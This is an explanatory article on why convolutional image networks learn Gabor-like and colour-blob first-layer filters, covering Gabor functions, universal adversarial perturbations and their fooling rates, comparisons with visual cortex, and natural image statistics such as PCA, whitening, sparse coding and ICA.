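# Gabor-like and colour-blob filters in convolutional networks: why they are learned and what they imply for vulnerability

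## What are filters, Gabor functions and universal perturbations?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes its input, usually an image, through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small arrays of learned weights that the layer applies at every position of its input. The first layer's filters act directly on the pixels, so their weights can be displayed as small colour pictures. In networks trained on photographs, most of these pictures are of two kinds. Some show a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the border, and resemble Gabor functions, which the physicist Dennis Gabor introduced in 1946. Others show a soft patch of one colour against its opposite.

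Adding a faint, carefully chosen pattern to a photograph can change the label that a convolutional network assigns to it, and some patterns work on most photographs. Several researchers suspect that this shared weakness is related to the shared filters. That suspicion needs its own evidence, because networks could learn striped filters for well-understood reasons and be fragile for different ones.

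### Images and filters

A computer stores a colour image as three arrays of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with values that usually run from 0 to 255. The online textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the example of a 200 by 200 pixel image, which holds 120,000 numbers. A first-layer unit with a separate weight for each number would need 120,000 weights. A filter needs far fewer because it covers only a small window of the image. The first-layer filters of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, cover 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each has 363 weights.

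To apply a filter, the network places the window on the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the window along by one pixel and repeats these steps until it has covered the whole image. The sums form a new array, called a feature map, which shows where in the image the filter gave a large response. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, goes through the operation in code.

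Take a filter of 3 by 3 weights for vertical edges, which appears in lecture slides from Brown University (2017), and two patches of a grey image:

```
filter          patch with an edge     flat patch
-1  0  1        50  50  200            50  50  50
-2  0  2        50  50  200            50  50  50
-1  0  1        50  50  200            50  50  50
```

On the patch with an edge, the top row gives −50 + 0 + 200 = 150, the middle row −100 + 0 + 400 = 300, and the bottom row 150 again, for a total response of 600. On the flat patch, every row cancels and the response is 0, as it would be on a flat patch of brightness 200. The filter measures how much brighter the right side of the window is than the left, whatever the overall brightness. An edge with the bright side on the left gives −600. A horizontal edge gives 0, because the left and right values in each row are equal. When the filter slides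 along a row of pixels with values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200, it returns 0, 600, 600, 0.

For a colour image, a filter has three such arrays of weights, one per channel, and the layer adds the three sums. It then adds a constant and usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. (Strictly, mathematicians reserve the word "convolution" for a version that flips the filter first. As D2L points out, this makes no difference when the weights are learned, since training would simply produce the flipped weights.)

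Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that reduces the error. D2L demonstrates this with a two-weight filter whose correct values are 1 and −1. The training procedure receives an image and the output that the correct filter should produce. After ten steps from a random start, one run reached 1.04 and −0.93. That exercise supplies the filter's desired output, but a network that learns to classify photographs receives an error signal only for its final label, which doesn't specify what a first-layer filter should look like. It is therefore surprising that separately trained networks end up with similar first-layer filters.

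### Spatial frequency and gratings

A grating is a pattern of stripes that fills the image, with brightness that varies as a sine wave. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance. Stripes that repeat every four pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel. The finest stripes a pixel grid can hold alternate between one light pixel and one dark pixel, which gives a frequency of 0.5. A grating also has an orientation, a contrast and a phase, which is the position of the stripes relative to a fixed point.

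Gratings matter because any image is a sum of them. UMass Boston's *Fourier analysis*, a teaching page on vision, compares the procedure to chemistry because it breaks an image down into simple components and can rebuild the image from them. The Fourier transform specifies how much of each sinusoidal signal an image contains (Fleet and Jepson, 2005, *Notes on Fourier Analysis*). It loses no information, so a list of pixel values and a list of gratings are two descriptions of the same image. The appendix *Linear Space-Invariant (LSI) Systems* treats them as two choices of basis, one made of points and one made of waves. Coarse gratings supply the broad layout of light and shade, and fine ones supply the detail. A sharp edge requires gratings of many frequencies whose stripes line up at the edge.

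Describing images in terms of gratings also makes filters easier to understand. Sliding a filter over a grating can change its contrast and phase, but not its frequency or orientation. This is a special case of the convolution theorem, which says that convolving an image with a filter is equivalent to multiplying their Fourier transforms. A single factor for each grating therefore measures how strongly the filter passes it.

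The vertical-edge filter has only nine weights, but it is somewhat selective for both orientation and frequency. It multiplies the contrast of vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels by 8, its maximum for vertical stripes. For stripes that repeat every sixteen pixels, the factor drops to about 3 because the left and right sides of the window differ less. For stripes that repeat every two pixels, it is 0 because the left and right columns always fall on equal values. Horizontal stripes also give 0.

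### The Gabor function

A grating's stripes run across the whole image, so you cannot tell where a zebra stands in a photograph from the amount of one grating in it. *Filter Banks*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision* by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, solves this by multiplying the grating by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that is highest in the middle and falls smoothly towards zero. The product is a Gabor function. Vision scientists use pictures of Gabor functions as test images, and Oxford University Press' *Gabor Patches* describes such a picture as "a sine wave grating seen through a Gaussian window".

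Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, use a real-valued form of it as a template for first-layer filters:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(ωx′ + ψ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The exponential is the window and the cosine is the wave. The two lines for x′ and y′ only rotate the coordinates. Four parameters control what the patch looks like.

| Parameter | What it sets | Effect on the picture |
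|---|---|---|
| θ | Orientation | Rotates the stripes. At θ = 0 they are vertical |
| ω | Spatial frequency | Sets the fineness of the stripes, which repeat every 2π/ω pixels |
| σ | Width of the window | Sets the size of the patch and so the number of visible stripes |
| ψ | Phase | Shifts the stripes under the window. At 0 a bright stripe sits in the centre. At 90 degrees one side of the centre is bright and the other dark |

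Some versions add a fifth parameter that stretches the window along the stripes. Alekseev and Bobe started their filters from a standard set with five frequencies and eight orientations. The finest stripes in that set repeat every 4 pixels and the coarsest every 16. In each filter, σ is half the distance between repeats, so each patch shows only two or three clear stripes.

The vertical-edge filter from the worked example is a very small Gabor function. With θ = 0, ω = a quarter of a cycle per pixel, ψ = −90 degrees and σ = about 0.85 pixels, the formula gives the same nine weights on a grid of nine pixels, up to a common scale. Like that filter, a Gabor function with one bright and one dark side gives exactly 0 on a flat patch. One with a bright stripe in the centre does not give exactly 0, but its response is negligible if the window is wide enough. When σ is half the distance between stripes,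 the response is less than 1% of what the Gaussian window alone would give.

The Gabor function is confined to a small part of the image, because its window is close to zero a few σ from the centre. It also has a fairly definite frequency. Its Fourier transform is a Gaussian bump around the frequency and orientation of the wave, with a mirror image on the opposite side because the function is real-valued. A narrower window makes the position more precise but the frequency less so. The bump has a width of 1/(2πσ) cycles per pixel, which is about 0.08 for σ = 2 pixels and 0.02 for σ = 8. A very wide window turns the Gabor function back into a grating, with an exact frequency and no location. No function can be narrow in both position and frequency, and the Gabor function achieves the best compromise mathematically possible, according to *Foundations of Computer Vision*. The same textbook adds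 that Gabor filters closely resemble the receptive fields of some cells in the mammalian visual cortex, meaning the patterns of light to which those cells react.

A learned filter never matches a Gabor function perfectly, so "Gabor-like filter" means a learned filter that a Gabor function describes well. The closeness of the fit can be measured.

### Colour-blob filters

The other common kind of first-layer filter is easiest to describe through its weights in the three channels. A simple example has a smooth bump of positive weights in red, the same bump with negative weights in blue, and zeros in green:

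```
red             green           blue
1  2  1         0  0  0         -1 -2 -1
2  4  2         0  0  0         -2 -4 -2
1  2  1         0  0  0         -1 -2 -1
```

The red weights add up to 16 and the blue weights to −16. On an orange patch with the values 255, 165 and 0 for red, green and blue, the response is 16 × 255 = 4,080. On a pure blue patch it is −4,080. On any grey patch the red and blue sums cancel and the response is 0. A black-and-white grating of any frequency also gives 0, because its three channels are equal at every pixel. The filter compares colours over a small area and does not respond to patterns of light and dark. By contrast, a black-and-white striped filter has weights that are about the same in all three channels and change sign across space.

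Learned colour-blob filters are larger and less tidy, and they also use other pairs of opposite colours, but they work on the same principle. They are mathematically related to Gabor filters. If the frequency in the Gabor formula is zero, the wave becomes a constant and only the Gaussian window remains. An idealised colour-blob filter is that window with opposite signs in different channels.

### Adversarial and universal perturbations

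An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, designed to make a network mislabel it. Usually, the attacker computes the direction in which a small change to one particular image would most affect the output, and must repeat the computation for each new image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one pattern could do the job for nearly all images, and coined the term "universal" for such a pattern. Write k(x) for the label that a network gives to image x, and v for the pattern. A universal perturbation then meets two conditions:

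- It is small: the size of v stays below a fixed bound.
- It works widely: k(x + v) differs from k(x) for a large share of images.

That share is the fooling rate, which other papers call the fool ratio or the universal evasion rate. It counts changed labels rather than errors, so an image that the network had already misclassified adds to the fooling rate if the pattern changes its label, even to the correct one.

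Of the several ways to bound a perturbation's size, the most important here is the maximum-change bound, which limits the change to any single pixel value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set it at 10, about 4% of the range from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere between 110 and 130. The resulting pattern is nearly invisible on most photographs, but the bound allows it to change every pixel by the full amount.

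The method builds the pattern v gradually, starting from zero, by going through a set of training images one at a time. If the current v already changes an image's label, the method moves on to the next image. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image across the network's decision boundary (the border between one label and another), adds that change to v, and trims the result back to the bound. It makes several passes over the images until the fooling rate reaches a chosen target.

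Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern in this way for each of six networks, using 10,000 training images, and tested it on 50,000 images not used to compute it. They also tried each pattern on the other five networks. The table shows each network's fooling rate for its own pattern and for the one computed on VGG-19.

| Network tested | Its own pattern | Pattern from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
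| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

The VGG-19 pattern transferred unusually well to other networks, but every pattern had a fooling rate of at least 39% on all six networks. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than the number of categories, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images. Further training on perturbed images helped VGG-F only a little, and a new pattern computed against the retrained network still had a fooling rate of 76.2%.

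These networks are old, so the percentages should not be read as estimates for current systems. Repeated runs on the same network produced patterns that looked alike even though they were almost uncorrelated pixel by pixel, which suggests that the type of texture matters more than its exact layout. The networks also tended to assign the perturbed images to a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, and they attributed the vulnerability to correlations between different parts of the decision boundary. Their explanation describes the network's overall geometry but does not identify which part of the network produces that geometry.

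Networks trained separately tend to learn similar Gabor-like and colour-blob filters in their first layer, and they tend to be sensitive to the same small patterns. Do the shared filters help cause this shared sensitivity, so that a texture made only of Gabor functions (Gabor noise) would disturb a network because it matches the filters?

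## What do trained networks learn in their first layer, and how general is the finding?

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, and pictures of them have become the standard illustration of Gabor-like and colour-blob filters. In 2012 the network was too large for the memory of a single graphics processor, so its designers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, split it between two, with 48 of these filters on each. After training, one processor held mostly colourless filters and the other mostly coloured ones. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, reports that this division appeared every time they trained the network.

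Each run began from different random weights, so the appearance of both kinds of filter does not depend on a particular set of starting weights. AlexNet's two halves exchange results at only some layers, and this restriction probably separates the two kinds by pushing filters that later layers combine onto the same processor. A network that runs on one processor has both kinds mixed in a single layer.

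### From one network to a general claim

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) claimed that networks trained on natural images all tend to learn Gabor-like and colour-blob filters in their first layer, whichever image collection and training objective are used. Their examples include AlexNet, which learned to classify labelled photographs, and two earlier systems that learned without labels, so the effect does not depend on labels. One of these earlier systems, from 2009, modelled which images are probable. The other, from 2011, learned to describe each image with only a few active features.

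This part of their paper reports common experience and gives no counts. Yosinski and colleagues add that researchers who get other filters when training on natural images tend to suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. That habit is a reason for some caution, because a researcher who sees odd filters may adjust the settings until the familiar ones appear and publish only the final version, which would make the rule seem more reliable than it is.

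What they did measure is whether one network can use another's filters. They divided the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, at random into two groups of 500. They then trained an eight-layer network closely modelled on AlexNet on each group. Call the groups A and B. The test has three steps:

1. Copy the first few layers of the network trained on A and freeze their weights.
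2. Add new layers with random weights on top, and train only these on B.
3. Compare the result with a network that learned all its layers on B.

Yosinski and colleagues call the copied layers general if the two perform equally well. They also ran a control in which the frozen layers came from a network trained on B itself, because freezing part of a network can lower performance wherever that part came from.

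Networks trained entirely on one group classified 62.5% of new images correctly. Replacing the first layer, or the first two, with layers from the other group barely reduced accuracy. Extending the replacement to the third layer reduced it slightly, and extending it to the fourth through seventh reduced it more. In the middle of the network, most of that loss also appeared in the control, so it came mainly from separating layers that had adapted to each other during training. Specialisation for the original categories became the main cause only in layers six and seven.

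Random filters did much worse. Accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers kept their untrained weights, and dropped to nearly chance with three or more. At least in this network, later layers could not easily make up for the lack of a learned first layer. Yosinski and colleagues warn that other layer sizes or another way of drawing the random weights might have narrowed the gap.

They also tried a harder split between 551 categories of mostly man-made things and 449 natural ones. The loss with seven layers copied was 25%, compared with 8% for the random split.

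First layers can be interchangeable without looking alike, because later layers can recombine the outputs of quite different filters. The experiment therefore supports the idea that first layers do a similar job, but the evidence that they look similar still comes from people inspecting them. Both networks also had the same architecture and were trained on photographs from the same collection. The result covers new categories of photographs, but it doesn't show that a first layer would transfer to a network with a different architecture or to other types of images, such as X-rays.

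### How closely do the filters match?

GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) is one of the six networks in the table of fooling rates. Most of its first-layer filters are also Gabor-like or compare one colour with another, but many of them are messy. A plausible explanation is that the error signal reached its early layers only weakly, as the network dates from 2014, before techniques that make deep networks much easier to train came into general use.

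In GoogLeNet and other networks, Gabor-like filters usually come in pairs, one the negative of the other. The vertical-edge filter from the worked example shows why this is useful. It responds negatively to an edge with the bright side on the left, so that edge disappears from the output if the layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The other filter in the pair responds positively to that edge. By adding the two outputs, the next layer can respond to a vertical edge whichever side is bright.

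Measuring how Gabor-like a filter is requires fitting the Gabor formula to it. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, fitted the formula to a layer of 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. The network was trained to classify greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their version of the formula has eight adjustable numbers: amplitude, frequency, phase, orientation, two for the position of the centre and two for the width and length of the window. Each filter has 49 weights, far more than the formula has adjustable numbers, so a good fit is not guaranteed.

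The mean correlation between the learned weights and the fitted Gabor functions was 92.61% for the 48 best-fitting filters. Squaring this suggests that the Gabor functions account for roughly 86% of the variation in those weights. The average excludes the other 16 filters, a quarter of the layer. Some filters in the layer had more complicated shapes that were neither striped nor round.

The 64 fitted filters in this network act on the output of an earlier layer, which has a single 11 by 11 filter and is modelled on a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. Training turned this single filter into a round spot with a surround of the opposite sign. When Bertoni and colleagues removed the earlier layer, so that the 64 filters received the image directly, they obtained a mixture of striped filters and round, Gaussian-like ones. This is the greyscale counterpart of the usual finding,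 with round filters in place of colour blobs.

### Small filters and small images

A close Gabor fit is weak evidence for filters of 3 by 3 pixels. They have only nine weights per channel, and a formula with eight adjustable parameters can closely match many arrangements of nine weights. The vertical-edge filter matches a Gabor function perfectly, but a row of three pixels is too short for several stripes that fade towards the border, so calling such a filter Gabor-like is correct but gives very little information.

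Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, had a similar difficulty when they sorted trained filters by shape. Their method worked for filters of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels but fitted 3 by 3 filters poorly. They suspect that patterns of only nine numbers are too similar to tell apart.

This limit affects well-known networks such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, which use 3 by 3 filters in all their convolutional layers. Yet the universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels in four networks whose first-layer filters measure 7 by 7 or 11 by 11 pixels. Networks can evidently share a weakness without having first-layer filters of the same size and visible shape. That weakness could still depend on units that work in the same way, because three layers of 3 by 3 filters together cover a 7 by 7 window and can produce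 a Gabor-like response.

Small images seem to be a more serious exception. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained a small network on colour images from CIFAR-10 and found patches of opposing colours in its first layer, but no oriented Gabor-like filters. Four copies of the network each used a different learning rule, and a fifth was left untrained. One rule was backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradients for gradient descent. The other three are more plausible as accounts of learning in the brain: feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights, predictive coding reduces prediction errors within each layer, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes weights according to the order in which simulated neurons fire.

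Leutenegger also scored each filter by dividing the highest value of its Fourier transform by the transform's average value. A filter that responds equally to all gratings scores 1, and one that is very selective for a single frequency and orientation scores much higher.

| Learning rule | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.99 | 0.52 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.82 | 0.36 |
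| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 1.79 | 0.47 |
| Predictive coding | 1.73 | 0.45 |
| No training | 1.73 | 0.45 |

Filters trained with backpropagation score 0.26 higher on average than those in the untrained network, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The difference between the averages may be real, but the spreads overlap, and many trained filters scored no higher than random ones. Leutenegger acknowledges that the score is crude. A smooth colour blob also has a concentrated Fourier transform, with its peak at or near zero frequency, so a high score does not necessarily indicate stripes.

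The untrained filters also showed patches of opposing colours, as random weights in three colour channels will. The patches in the trained networks are therefore poor evidence that those networks learned colour-blob filters. They may only mean that the first layer's weights had changed little from their random starting values. The backpropagation network still classified 75.0% of the test images correctly in a later re-run.

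Leutenegger considers the missing stripes consistent with training on CIFAR-10. But low resolution alone can't explain their absence, because Bertoni and colleagues obtained striped filters from images of the same size. Their experiment differed from Leutenegger's in several other ways.

| | Leutenegger | Bertoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Colour, 32 by 32 pixels | Greyscale, 32 by 32 pixels |
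| Training images | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 11 |
| Passes through the training images | 40 | Up to 400 |
| Evidence on shape | Inspection and a spectral score | Inspection and fitted Gabor functions |
| Result | Patches of opposing colours | Mostly striped filters |

Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so fewer images and shorter training could explain the difference as well as colour could. In the revised version of his paper, Leutenegger also warns that his main result, a comparison with brain scans, is not robust to the choice of analysis. He did not re-test the filter scores. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore an exception, but they are weak evidence that networks trained on small images do not learn Gabor-like filters.

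### Gabor functions or Gaussian derivatives?

The name "Gabor-like" suggests that the Gabor function is the right formula for the striped filters. At least one other fits about as well. Differentiating a Gaussian across the stripes gives a wavy curve that also fades on both sides:

first derivative: −(x / σ²) · exp(−x² / 2σ²)

second derivative: (x² / σ⁴ − 1 / σ²) · exp(−x² / 2σ²)

The first derivative of a Gaussian has one bright side and one dark side. The second has a dark stripe in the middle and a bright one on either side. Each further derivative adds a stripe. The filter's weights follow an ordinary Gaussian along the length of the stripes.

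Gaussian derivatives can closely resemble Gabor functions. For example, the cross-section of a Gaussian's second derivative with σ = 1 has a correlation of 0.99 with that of a Gabor function with σ = 1.5, ω = 1.55 and a phase of 180 degrees. The filters that Bertoni and colleagues selected had a lower mean correlation, 0.93, with their own Gabor fits, so fits of that quality can't show which formula describes the filters better. The formulas differ clearly only when a filter has many stripes, because a Gabor function can have any number of stripes in a window of a given size, while the number in a Gaussian derivative depends on the order of the derivative.

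Lindeberg (2025), in *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex*, prefers Gaussian derivatives on theoretical grounds. An object's image grows, shrinks or stretches as the observer's distance and viewing angle change. Lindeberg requires a family of filters that includes a match for each change, so that the visual system can compare its responses before and after. Gaussian derivatives of different sizes, orientations and degrees of elongation form such a family. His theory concerns the brain and does not predict what gradient descent will find, but it offers a reason for the shapes that does not rely on Gabor's trade-off between position and frequency.

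Babaiee and colleagues found related shapes in trained networks, though not in the first layer. They studied depthwise filters, which many recent convolutional networks use. A depthwise filter acts on one channel of its input, whereas an ordinary filter combines all of them. A separate step then mixes the channels.

They collected more than a million trained filters in each of two sizes, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels. For each size, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent every filter by a single number between 0 and 1. Varying this number produces a continuous series of shapes, and they labelled about ten recurring types by eye. The most basic is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped curve minus a wider one, which gives a bright centre with a dark surround. Others are its negative, its first and second derivatives, and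 cross-shaped variants.

Babaiee and colleagues counted a 7 by 7 filter as belonging to a type if its cosine similarity to one of the reconstructed shapes was above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. By this standard, they classified 97% of the filters in one version of ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network from 2023, but only 57% in another design, ConvMixer. The threshold is lenient, because at a similarity of 0.7 the reconstructed shape accounts for only about half of the variation in a filter's weights.

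Even so, it is striking that simple spots and stripes persist through the last layers of depthwise networks, because the deeper filters of ordinary convolutional networks have no obvious visible structure. A pattern of faint stripes could therefore match filters at many depths in a depthwise network, which would make it harder to attribute any disturbance to the first layer.

Babaiee and colleagues left out the first layer because they considered its filters to be Gabor-like already. In many newer networks, the first layer is a patching layer, whose window moves by its full width each time and so cuts the image into separate squares. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, begin with the same operation. But the paper cites AlexNet as support for calling the filters Gabor-like, and AlexNet's windows overlap because they are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at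 a time. The paper gives no fit or count for patching layers. Extending the description to vision transformers is a reasonable working assumption, but evidence from AlexNet is not enough to confirm it.

### The likeness to cells in the visual cortex

The comparison with the brain goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began to classify cells in the primary visual cortex in the late 1950s. As Lindeberg summarises their criteria, a cell counts as "simple" if it meets three conditions:

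- Light excites it in some parts of its receptive field and inhibits it in other, distinct parts.
- It roughly adds up these influences.
- The two influences cancel in diffuse, even light.

A striped first-layer filter fits this description well. Its positive and negative weights correspond to the excitatory and inhibitory regions, and they cancel or nearly cancel on a flat patch. Babaiee and colleagues cite Jones and Palmer's 1987 work for the match between Gabor functions and the cells themselves, and add that more recent studies matched the cells even better with derivatives of Gaussians. When the next layer adds the outputs of the pairs of opposite filters, it behaves somewhat like the cortex's "complex" cells, which respond to an edge largely regardless of its exact position or which side is bright.

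Part of the likeness comes from the design of the network. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums of pixel values, so the second condition holds even before training. The small window of each filter is also set by the design. The arrangement of the weights in parallel stripes and the balance between positive and negative weights have to come from training.

Similar filter shapes also don't guarantee that a network as a whole responds to images as the cortex does, or the reverse. Leutenegger compared responses using brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures. For each pair of pictures, he measured how differently the primary visual cortex responded to them, did the same for the first layer of his networks, and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the one trained by backpropagation. Using each picture's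 brightness alone gave 0.054. When he showed the networks the pictures at the resolution used in training, the untrained network lost its lead, and in a later analysis with standardised responses it scored slightly lower than the trained one. Because brightness alone does as well as a network on this test, the test is of little use for deciding whether that network has cortex-like filters.

People have Gabor-like cells in their visual cortex, yet they easily recognise photographs that carry a nearly invisible universal perturbation. Gabor-like filters at an early stage are therefore not enough to make a visual system vulnerable to such perturbations. Something else must contribute, such as how strongly a network's filters respond to faint patterns or how later layers use those responses.

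The likeness also doesn't show that brains and networks learn in the same way. Backpropagation sends an error signal backwards, in a separate phase, through the same connection weights that carried the image forwards. Leutenegger lists both features among the reasons to doubt that the brain uses it. Even if animals learn by some other means, they and the networks both receive images of the natural world.

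## What in natural images favours these filters?

Photographs have measurable regularities that random arrays of pixels lack, and animals and networks both learn from such images. The simplest regularities involve only pairs of pixels. They explain much about the colour filters, but not why the striped filters cover only a small patch. That depends on edges, which involve many pixels at once.

### Correlations between pairs of pixels

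Two neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show the same surface in the same light, so their values tend to be close. Pixels further apart are less alike. The variances of single pixels and the correlations between pairs are called second-order statistics.

The same regularity means that coarse gratings contribute far more to a typical photograph than fine ones. A grating's average contrast is usually approximated as proportional to 1/f, where f is its spatial frequency, which makes its power, the square of the contrast, proportional to 1/f². A grating that repeats every 4 pixels therefore has about a sixteenth of the power of one that repeats every 16. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009) covers this approximation in detail.

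Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns that account for most of the variance among image patches. It treats each patch as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, so a greyscale patch of 8 by 8 pixels is a point in 64 dimensions. A direction in this space can be drawn as a small picture, and measuring how far a patch lies along that direction is the same as applying the picture to the patch as a filter. The first principal component is the direction along which patches vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

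Suppose a patch has only two pixels, p and q, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The first principal component is (p + q)/√2, with variance 1.9, and the second is (p − q)/√2, with variance 0.1. The sum measures overall brightness and the difference measures fine detail, so the coarser pattern comes first.

The principal components of larger patches look like gratings because the correlation between two pixels depends on the distance and direction between them, but hardly at all on where in the patch they lie. Multiplying a patch by the covariance matrix, which lists the covariances of all pixel pairs, is therefore much like sliding a single symmetrical filter over an image. A principal component is a pattern that this operation rescales without changing its shape. Gratings meet this condition because a symmetrical filter changes only their contrast. A Gabor function is not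 a principal component, because it is a sum of gratings of different frequencies and the operation changes its shape by strengthening the coarse ones more than the fine ones.

The principal components of real patches match gratings only approximately, because the patches have borders. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) reports all 64 principal components of 8 by 8 patches from natural scenes. The components spread over the whole patch, and most look nothing like the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. The first few seem to have an orientation, but only because they consist of a handful of low frequencies. Images with the same power at each frequency but random phases, which look like cloudy noise, give components that look identical. This noise has no edges, so principal components can't reflect the edges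 in photographs.

### Why whitening doesn't settle the matter

Whitening removes the correlations and gives every direction the same variance. In the two-pixel example, it divides the sum by √1.9 and the difference by √0.1, so the long, thin cloud of data points becomes equally spread in all directions.

Rotating the cloud of whitened patches leaves its variances unchanged and its components uncorrelated. Infinitely many sets of filters therefore whiten the patches equally well, and second-order statistics cannot be used to choose among them. For patches of 12 by 12 pixels, the rotation has 10,296 free angles.

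Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, compared several sets of filters that remove pairwise correlations. One set consists of rescaled principal components, which have definite frequencies but spread over the whole patch. Another, symmetric whitening, changes the image as little as possible. Its filters are spots one pixel wide with a surround of the opposite sign, so they have a definite position but respond to a wide range of frequencies. Gabor-like filters lie between these extremes. All of these sets can remove the correlations equally well, so a preference for Gabor-like filters has to come from something else.

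### Edges and excess kurtosis

Second-order statistics measure how much of each grating the images contain, but not how the gratings line up to form edges. Bell and Sejnowski point out that an image is still recognisable when all its frequencies have equal strength, but looks like noise without its phase information.

The companion paper *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996) demonstrates the same limit with a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. Olshausen and Field recorded the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart and generated a new image with similar statistics, but it had no lines. When they recorded the statistics of whole 3 by 3 pixel blocks instead, short oriented lines appeared, although the blocks were much smaller than the distances covered by the pairs. Capturing a line or edge requires the joint statistics of at least three points.

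Most places in a photograph are fairly smooth, so a small edge filter gives a response close to zero there. It responds strongly at the occasional edge with the right position and orientation. Excess kurtosis measures this pattern of rare, strong responses. After the output is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, its excess kurtosis is the average of its fourth power minus 3, the average for a Gaussian variable.

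Suppose the vertical-edge filter from the earlier example gives 0 in 90% of cases, and 600 or −600 equally often in the rest. Its standard deviation is about 190, and dividing by that turns the strong responses into ±√10. The variance is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, the average fourth power is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the excess kurtosis is 7. A Gaussian output with the same variance would be at least √10 from zero less than 0.2% of the time.

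Mixing makes outputs more Gaussian. If you add two independent outputs of this kind and rescale the sum to variance 1, the excess kurtosis falls to 3.5. With ten, it falls to 0.7. A grating-shaped filter covers the whole patch, so it mixes the contributions of all the edges in it, while a small striped filter mixes fewer.

### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field turned this idea into a learning method. Sparse coding describes each patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φ, called basis functions, in which most of the weights a are close to zero. The method minimises a cost with two parts:

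E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first part is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, where λ sets the importance of the penalty and σ sets the scale of the weights. One penalty they used was S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, two active weights of 1 each give a total penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of √2 gives 1.10, although the sum of squares is 2 in both cases. The penalty therefore favours a few strong weights over many moderate ones.

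Learning alternates between two steps. The first finds the weights for each patch that minimise the loss while the basis functions stay fixed. The second uses gradient descent to adjust the basis functions to improve the reconstructions.

Olshausen and Field started with 192 random basis functions of 16 by 16 pixels and trained them on patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They had first roughly whitened the photographs and removed the finest detail. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the functions were striped and confined to a small area, and together they covered the different positions, orientations and frequencies. On average, the functions were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the receptive fields of simple cells.

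The excess kurtosis of the weights was 20, up from 7.0 with the random functions. The starting value was well above zero because the penalty pushes weights towards zero whatever the basis functions are. Some of the sparseness therefore comes from the method and some from the match between the functions and the images.

Olshausen and Field used artificial images to check whether the method had a built-in preference for stripes. It learned single pixels from images built from a few active pixels, gratings from images built from a few gratings, and Gabor functions only from images that contained Gabor functions. This makes it much more likely that the striped functions learned from photographs reflect localised, oriented structure in the photographs.

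### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from a different goal, which is to find filters whose outputs are statistically independent. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, because knowing one output must reveal nothing about another. Two uncorrelated outputs are still dependent if, for example, they tend to be strong in the same patches.

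If an image is a sum of independent, non-Gaussian sources, a filter that responds to several of them has a more Gaussian output than one that isolates a single source. One can therefore look for independent sources by searching for the filters with the least Gaussian outputs, using kurtosis as a measure of non-Gaussianity. Whitening the images first keeps differences in variance from affecting the search.

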